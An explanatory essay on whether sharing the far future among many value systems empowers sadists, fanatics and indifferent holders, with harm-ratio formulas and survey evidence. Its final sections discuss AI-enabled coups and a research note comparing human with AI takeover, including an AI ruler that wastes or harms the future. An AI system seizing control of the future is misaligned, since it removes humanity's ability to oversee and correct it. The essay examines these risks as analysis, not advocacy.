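# Whether giving every value system a share of the future also empowers the worst ones

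## What it would mean to share out the future, and who might misuse a share

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which the most important thing about some present decisions is their effect on the far future. Much of the early longtermist writing dealt with how humanity might avoid destroying itself. More recent work is about who will control the future's resources if humanity survives, and what they will do with them. Some writers think no single party should control them all. They would give a share to each of many value systems (a value system is a person's or group's settled view of what is worth bringing about), so that the future does not depend on one of them being right. The objection is that some people value the suffering of others, and a rule that gives everyone a share would give them one too.

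### Why the first division might last

Past divisions of power did not last, because rulers died, their successors changed course, and rivals caught up. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on how events of this century could shape the very long run, describes two developments that may end this pattern. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less everything a human mind can do. A human government cannot guarantee that the next generation will keep its constitution, but an AI system instructed to enforce one could in principle do so indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals have not drifted.

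The other development is the settlement of space. The paper estimates that roughly 10^22 (ten billion trillion) star systems are within reach. Star systems may well be defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. An attacker has to aim across light-years, while the defender can surround itself with dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. If so, whoever settles a region first may keep it. All of this is conjecture about technology that nobody has built, and the physics of interstellar war is especially uncertain. Still, the paper rates such a lock-in (a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave) as at least as likely this century as extinction, and even a modest chance of it makes the first division matter.

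The outcome could take two broad forms. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, one decision-maker effectively controls the whole future. This could be a world government, a dictator whose AI systems outclass everyone else's, or an AI system. In a multipolar future, several independent holders keep lasting power, as states do now. A holder is any person, group, or state that controls a share, or an AI system that controls one on their behalf. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance that the arrival of transformative AI will be multipolar, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of extreme ideologies. The essay's own reasoning is that several American companies and China are in contention and nobody has an insurmountable lead.

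Whether a future has a singleton or is multipolar does not fully determine whether resources are deliberately shared. A singleton might choose to divide resources among many groups, and a multipolar future might result from a scramble in which nobody agreed to share anything.

In the most literal sense, a share of the future could be territory. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that different groups might end up with different regions of space, roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. A share could also be computing power. Future populations may consist largely of digital minds, meaning software that might be conscious, and a holder could then receive a quota of computation on which to run whatever minds it likes. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer. A third possibility is a vote in a joint decision, such as equal representation for every living human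 in a long period of deliberation before anyone does anything irreversible.

How much power a share gives a group depends on what is being shared. A group with one percent of the territory decides everything that happens there, while a group with one percent of the votes under majority rule decides almost nothing unless the other votes split evenly. If the parties bargain instead of voting, the group's influence falls somewhere in between and depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. The objection that sharing out the future empowers the worst value systems is therefore strongest for territory and computing power, because a group can use its share as it likes. Voting lets a majority stop a torturer, but it also lets the majority ban whatever a harmless minority most values.

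### The case for sharing

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the main argument for sharing out the future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In their example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would be content with what the essay calls common-sense utopia: a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, free to live much as they please, with war and environmental ruin behind them. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its total wellbeing, so they think twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. If the first group got the Milky Way and the second got every other reachable galaxy, each would have a future very close to the best it could imagine.

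If the common-sense utopians get the Milky Way, with its few hundred billion stars, the total utilitarians give up less than one part in ten billion of the whole. The common-sense utopians lose nothing they care much about, because their satisfaction levels off once they have a splendid society, and one galaxy is ample for that. The example works because the two groups want different amounts, in different places. Other differences could also make sharing work. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, some might care only about our own solar system, and some might want their goods soon while others are willing to wait. Where two groups both want as much as possible of the same thing for rival purposes, there is much less to gain, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say.

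They also argue that nobody knows which moral view is correct, and that if only a handful of people hold power, the correct view is less likely to be among theirs. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would in expectation achieve less than one percent of its possible value. Some of these arguments moved his estimate close to ten percent, and further analysis brought it back to between five and ten.

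### The objection

A third group might ask for a galaxy in order to build a hell in it. If a good division is one that gives every holder nearly all it wants, this group's claim is as good as the others'. But the two-galaxy example looks attractive partly because neither side does anything in its share that the other finds appalling. If people are being tortured in the third galaxy, neither the total utilitarians nor the common-sense utopians get nearly all they want. The victims would also have had no part in the agreement.

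Scale alone gives some reason to worry about even a small malign share. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* illustrates this with a share of one percent. Today, fanatical regimes rule only a small fraction of the world's population, which limits the damage they can do. But one percent of the reachable universe would be about 10^20 star systems, and a regime controlling that many could cause more suffering than has occurred in all of human history.

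### Three kinds of malign holder

A malign holder is one who would use a share to cause intense suffering. The term describes what a holder would do with resources and never applies to a whole religion, nation or people. Three quite different motives can lead a holder to cause such suffering, and how other holders can respond depends on the motive.

Sadists want others to suffer for its own sake, for the pleasure or sense of power it brings. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale), sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who want others to suffer may also be unusually keen on power and unusually good at getting it. But they are mostly selfish, and a credible threat can deter a sadist who values his own life and comfort. One can also offer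 him something he likes better, though rewarding a person for refraining from cruelty gives him a reason to threaten more of it. Argument is the least effective approach, because his wish does not rest on a belief that facts could overturn, and he may still endorse it on reflection.

Fanatics cause suffering because they think the victims deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their readiness to use any means. Plenty of ordinary people also believe that wrongdoers should suffer, but they usually have in mind few wrongdoers and a punishment that ends. Fanaticism can remove both limits. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier post on the same theme, points out that the "wrongdoers" may be everyone who rejects the ideology,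 and so most of humanity.

Deterrence works badly on a fanatic who expects paradise for dying, and interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many of them literally believed this. Trade works badly too, because he sees a bargain over sacred things as betrayal, and an offer of money can harden his position. He is also hard to persuade because he has decided in advance that no evidence will count, even though his wish, unlike the sadist's, depends on claims about the world that may be false.

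It is unclear how firmly this holds. The fanaticism essay itself grants that many followers are conformists or opportunists, and that many true believers can reform. Germany and Japan both adopted democratic values after 1945, but they did so after total defeat, when their old rulers had lost control of the territory. A division of the future that guaranteed every holder its share would rule out such a loss of control.

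The indifferent holder wants labour, food, knowledge or scenery, and does not bother to prevent the suffering that results. The Center on Long-Term Risk's historical example is slavery, since slaveholders mostly did not aim at suffering but permitted it because they gave their victims no moral weight. Its present-day example is factory farming. Farms killed at least ten billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 on, and about seventy billion a year by 2020. Future examples might include digital minds that do the computing for an interstellar civilisation, simulations of evolution detailed enough that the simulated animals feel pain, and planets where settlers introduce wildlife and then leave it to suffer hunger and disease.

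If engineers can easily design minds that do the work without suffering, the problem may largely take care of itself. If that takes effort, an indifferent holder has no strong reason to make it. He is still the easiest of the three to deal with, because a fine, a boycott or a payment can change his incentives. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that a minority who care about digital minds could pay a majority who don't to treat those minds better, provided the improvement is cheap. Persuasion is possible but slow, judging by farm animals, whose numbers have kept rising through decades of public criticism.

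Real regimes mix these types. According to the fanaticism essay, the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strongly sadistic or narcissistic traits, while their followers are often ordinary people in search of meaning. The same regime may also run its labour camps for economic reasons. A neighbour who wants to bargain with such a regime has to take all of these motives into account.

### What the objection has to establish

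The objection needs five claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Malign holders exist.
2. They would obtain shares of the future and keep them.
3. They would use those shares to cause suffering.
4. That suffering would outweigh the good that others do with comparable resources.
5. The other holders could not stop them, or would not.

Surveys and psychological experiments are the most direct evidence on the first claim, because researchers can ask people whether they want others to suffer or watch what they do when they have the chance. But people give up nothing by answering a questionnaire. Death tolls partly make up for this weakness. We can learn more about what people ultimately want from deliberate killing than from famine or disease, and what powerful people want will matter more as technology removes unintended harms.

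The second claim depends a good deal on the rule for dividing shares. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts three states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern, which together produce about half a percent of the world's output. It also estimates, very roughly, that six to twelve percent of the world's population are fanatics. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that dividing the future equally per person, which sounds fairer, could give fanatics a larger share than dividing it by existing power. Judging whether a malign holder could keep its share requires looking at the history of state sovereignty and guessing about AI, which might let a regime crush every revolt and even keep the same ruler alive indefinitely.

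The third claim has the least evidence, because nobody has ever controlled a galaxy, and the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards ends other than suffering. But one argument points the other way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss it as a reason for optimism about altruism. People's selfish wants are quickly satisfied, so a person who becomes a billion times richer will spend most of the new wealth on whatever want is slowest to satisfy. That may be helping others if the person is kind, but it may be punishment if they believe that sinners should suffer without limit, and great wealth would then make things worse.

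The fourth claim is partly about value, so settling it takes formal argument and moral philosophy. Suffering-focused views give more weight to reducing suffering, above all intense suffering, than to creating happiness. On the strictest versions, no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, so any malign share at all is enough to support the objection. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) reports draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views and reaches a much milder conclusion, that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness.

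The weight matters, but so do the resources needed to produce suffering. It is far easier to cause humans terrible pain than great joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* attributes this to evolution, since an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few minutes but can never gain as much in that time. Minds that engineers design from scratch need not have this imbalance.

The fifth claim is based on history. States have sometimes stopped atrocities beyond their borders, but far more often they have not. Governments have declined to intervene because it was costly, because they respected sovereignty, or because they did not want to look like colonisers. In future there may be another reason, since people who doubt that digital minds can suffer are unlikely to go to war to protect them. It is uncertain how well the record of states applies to holders with advanced AI, and defence dominance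 complicates the comparison further. If star systems really are that hard to capture, outsiders cannot rescue a malign holder's victims, but the holder cannot easily conquer its neighbours either, so most of the harm stays inside its own borders.

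## Theory: how small a malign share could cancel the good done with the rest

Suppose that every holder either does good with its resources or causes suffering with them, and let the future be worth 1 if good holders control all of it. If malign holders control a share m, the good holders have 1 − m left and create that much value. The malign holders take away m × r, where r is the harm ratio: the disvalue a malign holder creates with one unit of resources, divided by the value a good holder creates with one unit. The total is

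(1 − m) − m × r

The future's net value is zero when 1 − m = m × r, so the break-even share is m = 1/(1 + r). The future is better than an empty universe if malign holders control less than this share, and worse if they control more.

In practice, holders seldom devote their whole share to one purpose. A regime that tortures unbelievers also has to house its followers and guard its borders. If it spends only a fraction s of its share on harm, and the rest does neither good nor harm, the total becomes (1 − m) − m × s × r and the break-even share rises to 1/(1 + s × r).

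| Harm ratio (r) | Break-even share if malign holders spend everything on harm | If they spend a tenth | If they spend a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The damage depends only on the product of s and r. A holder who spends a hundredth of its share on harm at r = 1,000 does as much damage as one who spends its whole share on harm at r = 10.

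Moorhouse and MacAskill do the same calculation for resources used to carry out threats. If the worst possible harms take up 1 percent of all resources, and bads weigh the same as goods, the future loses 2 percentage points of its possible value, one because those resources do no good and one because they do harm. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future is worse than nothing.

The formula also gives the r at which a given share cancels the good done with the rest. For a share of 1 percent, r must be at least 99. The three states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies produce half a percent of world output, and a share that size would require an r of about 200. If fanatics are 6 to 12 percent of the world's people and resources were divided equally among everyone, an r between about 7 and 16 would be enough. These figures are only illustrations, since most fanatics have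 never tortured anyone and few would use a galaxy's resources to do so. Still, they show that the rule for dividing resources can matter as much as the harm ratio.

A malign share well below break-even also does damage. Each percentage point of the future in malign hands lowers its total value by 1 + r points, so at r = 10 a malign share of 5 percent removes 55 percent of the future's potential value.

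### What goes into the harm ratio

The harm ratio, r, is the product of three factors: how much a unit of suffering counts against an equal unit of happiness, how much energy and matter it takes to produce each, and how close the holders on each side come to producing the most their resources allow. The first is a moral judgement, and the other two are matters of fact.

How close holders come to the maximum could matter more than anything else. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay before *Convergence and Compromise* in the same series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the value of different uses of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than nearly all the others. Wealth and city sizes follow distributions of this kind, and experiences may too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents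 rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, but it fits the idea that the best and worst experiences are far more intense than ordinary ones.

If so, r depends a great deal on how efficiently each side produces value or suffering. If good holders fill their planets with contented people and reach a tenth of the value that the best use would give, while a malign holder produces suffering as efficiently as physics allows, then r is 10, even if suffering gets no extra weight and takes no fewer resources to produce than value. But if the malign holder builds a traditional hell for biological sinners, while some of the good holders run vast numbers of minds designed for bliss, r could be a thousandth or less, and the malign share would hardly matter.

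The malign holder's motive probably affects which of these we get. A sadist who wants as much suffering as possible has reason to look for the most efficient way to produce it. A fanatic needs victims he regards as sinners, and mass-produced minds may not qualify. An indifferent holder gains nothing from making suffering intense, so his r and s are both likely to be low, but there may be many more holders like him.

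### Giving suffering extra weight

Classical utilitarians hold that a unit of suffering and an equal unit of happiness cancel out. People with suffering-focused views give suffering more weight, which raises r directly. MacAskill reports weights of four to ten from draft work on moral uncertainty. These would put the break-even share between 20 and 9 percent if nothing else affected r.

One argument for giving suffering extra weight is that its presence is a problem for someone, while the absence of pleasure is a problem for nobody, as long as no existing being goes without it. Magnus Vinding, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, makes this argument in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. He is replying to MacAskill's claim that any argument for thinking it bad to create a miserable life also supports thinking it good to create a flourishing one. Vinding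 also points to theories on which happiness is the absence of cravings and frustrations, so that no state is better than untroubled contentment. Lukas Gloor, who has written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends a similar view, which he calls tranquilism.

If Vinding and Gloor are right, the formula changes more than it would with a high weight, because good holders who create happy beings add nothing to the total. There is then no gain for malign holders to cancel, and any malign share makes the future worse than an empty one. A classical utilitarian will say that this undervalues happiness, because it implies that a universe full of joy is no better than a lifeless one, which most people find hard to believe.

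Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) reaches a conclusion nearly as strong without denying that happiness is good. Its first premise is that some number of lives in terrible agony is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad. Its second is that adding a happy population to the world, however large, makes things worse overall if enough slightly bad lives come with it. The group in agony is worse than those slightly bad lives, however many it takes, so it also more than cancels the happy population. It follows that no amount of happiness can make up for that group.

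The argument also needs some technical assumptions about how to rank populations, and Mogensen calls its conclusion striking. A classical utilitarian can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise and accepting that enough pinpricks are worse than torture. Someone who cannot accept that has a reason to think that r has no upper limit once the suffering is severe enough.

Simon Knutsson (2022) argues that harming others is bad in itself, apart from what the victims feel, and that no good act can counterbalance it. If so, a torturer's galaxy contains two evils, the agony and the torturing. But his list of bad acts and traits also includes ignoring harms for the sake of supposed goods, and not being pained by other people's misery. By that standard, nearly everyone who holds a share of the future does badly. Knutsson accepts this, and thinks the world is already bad. His view therefore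 does little to distinguish malign holders from ordinary ones.

### The objection that no future would pass

Lexical priority for suffering, the view that preventing extreme suffering matters more than any amount of happiness, reduces the break-even share to zero. Critics object that the view makes almost any large future worse than an empty universe, whether or not that future is shared out. In a civilisation spread over billions of stars, somebody will die in agony from a disease or an accident even if everyone who holds a share is kind, and on this view one such death outweighs everything else.

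A related objection is that views that add up all suffering, mild and severe, and count nothing else imply that a small hell is better than a near-perfect paradise with so many inhabitants that their minor pains add up to more suffering. A lexical view avoids this because it holds that no number of minor pains adds up to agony, but it still implies that the paradise is bad if one inhabitant is in agony.

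Suffering-focused ethicists reply that the rival views have consequences at least as hard to accept. An essay by Vinding in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) compares these repugnant conclusions. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then an atrocity of astronomical size is acceptable as long as it comes with a large enough paradise, which Vinding calls the astronomical atrocity problem. The problem applies to dividing up the future, because a classical utilitarian who accepts r = 1 has to say that a universe with 40 percent of its galaxies given over to torture is better than nothing. The utilitarian can answer that nobody is good at imagining the happiness in the other 60 percent. It would be hard to settle this by comparing intuitions, because both sides rely on numbers that we cannot picture.

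There is also a practical reply, which is that bargaining for safeguards may work better than trying to stop space settlement. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70 percent that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He does not count happiness, so the figure is not an estimate of total value. The causes he describes, such as newly introduced wildlife and simulated minds, do not require anyone to be sadistic, and he finds it plausible that the largest will be something nobody has foreseen. Yet he does not try to stop settlement, because he thinks that somebody would go ahead anyway and that people who care most about suffering would gain more by letting others settle space in return for safeguards.

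Someone with lexical priorities can still rank futures by how much extreme suffering they contain. The break-even share is of little use to them, because nearly every future is below zero by their standards. They care about whether dividing resources would lead to more extreme suffering than the alternatives.

### What surveys show about the weight

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans, mostly recruited through a website that pays people for small online tasks, how they weigh happiness against suffering. In one experiment, 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the others were always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants gave the percentage of happy people that would make it better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was about 76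 percent, which implies a break-even share of 24 percent unhappy people and a harm ratio of about 3. Participants who instead imagined that every life had the same mixture of happy and unhappy time gave almost the same answer, 75 percent.

The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. To test this, the researchers told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people who had them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average fell to about 61 percent, a ratio of roughly 1.5. The most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51. So many people seem to weigh happiness and suffering equally once they accept that the intensities match, while others seem to give suffering somewhat more weight.

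An experiment with 356 participants gives a reason not to turn these answers into exact ratios. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with 1 point either way for very mild feelings. Someone who added up the points would want about 99 percent of people to be happy if the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, and about 1 percent if the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild. The average answers were 82 and 62 percent. Participants responded to intensity, but far less than they would have by adding up the points, and they seem to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people in every case.

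Averages of percentages also hide extreme views. Someone who wants a thousand happy people for every tortured one has to answer 99.9 percent, only 24 points above the average. In a small pilot study by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, 14 people could press an imaginary button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the least pleasure anyone would accept in exchange was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said no number would be enough. Taken literally, a ratio of 800 to 1 gives a break-even share of about an eighth of a percent. But pressing the button means hurting someone who has not agreed to it, and many people refuse to do that even when they think the result would be better.

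People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. When 157 participants judged the effect of adding one person to a world of a million neutral people, they thought an extremely happy person improved the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one worsened it. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to count for more.

Vinding's organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that ordinary people's views, on average, support its position that preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings should take priority. An earlier survey by the economist Spears, which Caviola and colleagues review, partly fits this claim. In that survey, 69 percent of participants preferred a smaller population to a larger one when the lives were bad, but only 35 percent preferred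 the larger one when the lives were good. But some participants were worried about overpopulation, which would also explain the difference.

Together, the surveys suggest that the typical American gives suffering between one and three times the weight of happiness. They don't show whether that weight is correct or how few resources it will take to create suffering. If r is in the hundreds, it will be because of strong moral views that few participants expressed, or because future technology makes suffering easy to create.

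### Whether suffering is cheaper to make than happiness

In animals, intense pain is easier to produce than intense pleasure, probably because of evolution. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman asks whether this would also be true of engineered minds. He imagines computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and hardware that does the same for pain, which he calls dolorium. A civilisation that used even a modest part of a galaxy for either would create so much pleasure or pain that the amount in ordinary human and animal life would be negligible by comparison.

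Shulman assumes by default that hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient. If pleasure and pain need access to conscious reflection, memory and decision-making, they need it equally. The evolutionary pressures that made pain so strong in animals don't apply to an engineer who is only trying to maximise one or the other. If Shulman is right, giving pleasure and pain equal weight makes r = 1, and the future is good overall as long as hedonium is moderately more common than dolorium. He thinks quite weak benevolence could be enough to make it so.

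The commenter Gwern objected that the asymmetry goes deeper than evolution. Gwern argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pleasure goes with order and pain with disorder, pleasure will always take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that pain goes with disorder in animals only because evolution attached it to damage, and that designers need not copy this connection. Gwern then distinguished between minds sealed off from the world and minds with accurate information about it. If a mind of the second kind wants the world to be a certain way, it can be satisfied only if the world really is that way, which may take a lot of resources.

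This matters for the harm ratio because good holders may not want sealed-off bliss. Many people think a good life needs real friendships and real achievements, while a torturer has no similar requirement. If good holders insist on real friendships and achievements, r could be well above 1 even if hedonium and dolorium take the same resources to produce.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. One proposal defines a unit as the smallest difference a person can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for purpose-built hardware. He adds that Shulman leaves out the resources needed to design the hardware, which might be lower for pain. Even if the same energy produced equal totals of pain and pleasure,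 the worst pain could still be far more intense than the best pleasure, which matters a great deal to anyone who gives extreme suffering special weight.

Ole Martin Moen is more hopeful about a common scale. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, he argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension, as hot and cold are. That would answer part of Knutsson's worry but leave open how far the dimension extends in each direction. Vinding doubts that it extends equally far in both. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, he suggests that we mostly act to satisfy bothersome needs, and that there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment.

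Equal efficiency (r = 1) is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured r, and uncertainty about it does not by itself justify assuming r = 1. Suppose dolorium is equally likely to be ten times or one tenth as efficient as hedonium. If you hold the value of hedonium fixed, the average harm ratio is about 5 and the break-even share is about 17 percent. If you hold the disvalue of dolorium fixed instead, the break-even share is about 83 percent. The answer depends on the choice of units, which is a version of Knutsson's complaint.

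### When value has a ceiling

The formula assumes value is linear in resources, so two good galaxies are twice as good as one. On this view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-perfect future across the whole reachable universe, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed splendid society in our solar system. Many people find that absurd, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as one reason to think value might have a ceiling.

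A ceiling on the value of the entire universe changes little in practice. The universe is probably so large, with so many other civilisations in it, that humanity can change the total only slightly, and a curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. To matter, the ceiling has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. Awkwardly, views of this kind can favour one option even when another gives the universe as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

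Anyone who accepts such a ceiling must also decide whether to subtract the bads from the goods before or after applying it. Suppose a future contains 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad. If we subtract first, the ceiling applies to 9 units, and the future is nearly as good as one with 10. If we cap goods and bads separately, the 10 units of good may already be so close to the ceiling that the last few add almost nothing, while the 1 unit of bad counts almost in full.

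Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling leaves the break-even share at 1/(1 + r), but the value of the future drops sharply once the malign share passes that point. At r = 10, a malign share of 9 percent leaves a surplus of good equal to about 10^20 star systems. If one splendid solar system is enough to reach the ceiling, that future would be almost perfect, while a malign share of 9.2 percent would make it a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this hard to believe, since it means that one extra happy solar system could turn a universe with a million galaxies of suffering from worthless into excellent.

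With separate limits, a tiny malign share is enough to cancel the good done with the rest. Suppose that one splendid star system provides half the maximum value, and that one full of bads subtracts the same amount. Among the 10^22 star systems within reach, a single bad one then keeps the total at or below half of the maximum. If there is no floor and each further bad star system subtracts as much as the first, a second one brings the total down to zero, so the break-even share is two parts in 10^22.

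MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a floor is implausible. Close to a floor, any amount of further suffering would barely lower the total value, so a small gain in happiness could outweigh it. They conclude that separate limits with no floor are perhaps the least implausible way to have a ceiling.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the combinations. They assume that a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes into carrying out threats, but the result is the same whatever the reason for the suffering. They define a mostly great future as one with more than half the value of the best achievable future.

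| How goods and bads combine | Weight of bads | Prospect if a small fraction of resources causes suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, bads subtracted first | Not much heavier than goods | A mostly great future is likely |
| Ceiling, bads subtracted first | Much heavier | A mostly great future is unlikely |
| Ceiling, separate limits, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | Any | At most zero |
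| Ceiling, separate limits, with no floor or a much deeper one | Any | Probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling | Not much heavier | Uncertain |
| No ceiling | Much heavier | A mostly great future is unlikely |

In the case with no ceiling and roughly equal weights, a malign share of 1 percent lowers the total by only 2 points. The outlook there is still uncertain because the good holders may disagree with each other. If they want rival things from the same resources, most of the value on any one view is lost whether or not a malign holder exists.

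Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend being very uncertain about which of these views is right. The two with separate limits are the most alarming, but they share a problem with lexical priority. Even a single benevolent ruler of 10^22 star systems would probably let one or two go terribly wrong, so on these views nearly every large future is bad. If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, though, the amount of suffering still matters, and a malign holder of 1 percent of the stars could cause something like 10^20 times as much of it as one such accident.

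## Theory: one ruler who may be malign, or a malign minority for certain

If a single ruler controls the whole future, that ruler may be malign, and then nobody else has any resources left to do good with. Critics who reject dividing the future because some torturers would get a share therefore also have to show that a single ruler would do better.

### Why the two options come out equal

Let p be the probability that the singleton is malign. A benign singleton creates a value of 1 and a malign one creates −r, so the expected value is

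(1 − p) − p × r

This is the formula for a division, with the probability p in place of the malign share m. If p equals m, the two options have the same expected value, whatever the harm ratio r. If r is 20 and p and m are both 2 percent, that value is 0.58. The division is certain to be worth 0.58, while the singleton has a 98 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 2 percent chance of being worth −20.

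The same holds for any number of value systems. Suppose a thousand groups each have some fraction of the galaxies. Someone who thinks value is proportional to resources should be indifferent between this division and a lottery for the whole universe in which each group's chance of winning equals its fraction.

The tie depends on four assumptions. Good and harm must both be proportional to resources. The holders must leave each other alone, with no trade, threats, wars or rescues. Whoever compares the options must care only about expected value. And the ruler must be no more or less likely to be malign than a randomly chosen unit of resources. The last assumption is not far-fetched. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that rulers chosen by lot or by inheritance would be as likely to be malevolent as the rest of the population.

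The gap between the options is (p − m) × (1 + r). The harm ratio r scales the gap, but only p and m determine which option is better. At r = 20, each percentage point of difference between p and m changes the gap by 0.21.

### Who would end up as sole ruler

A sole ruler is unlikely to be chosen at random. Suppose that people who seize sole power are five times as likely to be malign as the average holder of a share, so that p is 10 percent and m is 2 percent. At r = 20 the division is still worth 0.58, but the singleton is worth −1.1. If humanity instead chose its ruler so carefully that p fell to 0.5 percent, the singleton would be worth about 0.9.

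Althaus and Baumann give reasons to expect the higher figure. They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Such people often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. Without the rule of law, people who are reluctant to kill or betray are at a disadvantage.

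Other people are also bad at noticing when someone is malign. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Psychologists may know least about the most dangerous cases, because most studies of psychopaths use prison inmates and so miss those who were never caught.

This supports a p higher than m but does not give a number. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may see more signs of malevolence in rulers who did great harm, and they name autocrats whose policies were relatively beneficial, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain. Their category is also wider than that of malign holders. For example, it includes narcissists, and one who wants the whole world to worship him may be satisfied with statues and parades.

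According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the candidates for sole ruler will probably be a few executives of AI companies or a few government officials. Only a handful of organisations develop the most advanced AI, and there may be fewer as costs rise or governments take over. The head of such a project could demand exclusive access to its best systems, citing security. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superintelligent AI systems, which could speed up weapons research and help that person seize power in other ways.

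A small group might not need a coup to take power. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how such a group could become so rich that existing institutions no longer matter. In an interview with the organisation, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the most comfortable life, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes.

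The route to power probably affects how malign the ruler is likely to be. Violent seizures favour people who are willing to kill, and according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most fanatical rulers came to power through coups or revolutions. Fanatics want total victory, cooperate well with each other and have few scruples about terror. But AI might let people seize power by manipulation, with little bloodshed, and those who would never order a massacre might then try it. The essay concludes that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. Even a small difference matters if the harm ratio is high. With m at 2 percent and p at 3 percent, the singleton is worth 0.37 and the division 0.58.

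In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, Davidson (2025) expects a person who seized power to be self-obsessed, with dark traits, and to be capable of causing suffering out of sadism or revenge. But he also suggests that such people often do harm as a means to something else, and that someone who already rules the world, with amazing technology and plenty of everything, has less reason to mistreat anyone. If he is right, many ruthless rulers would not be malign, and p would be well below the share of ruthless people among the winners. Sadists would still count towards p, as would fanatics, who regard punishment as a duty.

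Davidson mainly compares human rulers with AI ones. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, because evolution often rewarded cruelty in humans and developers try not to reward it in AI. An AI ruler might still waste the future on things of no value to anyone. If it had a 50 percent chance of doing that and a 0.5 percent chance of being malign, the expected value at r = 20 would be about 0.4, which is worse than the division but much better than a human ruler with a p of 10 percent. Both probabilities are invented, and Davidson warns that an AI takeover would be evidence that the training had failed.

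Dividing the future would also involve some selection for malevolence if existing governments and companies negotiated the shares, because their leaders rose through the same competition for power as any would-be dictator. *What is malevolence*, an essay on dark traits and their measurement, argues that the risk would be significant even if those who control transformative AI were only as malevolent as the general population, and it expects people in power to be substantially worse. If so, m rises as well as p. Seizing everything probably selects for malevolence more strongly than joining the negotiations does, because it requires a willingness to dispossess everyone else. As Davidson notes, though, that willingness is stronger evidence about someone's respect for other people's rights than about their ultimate goals, so some usurpers may have good aims.

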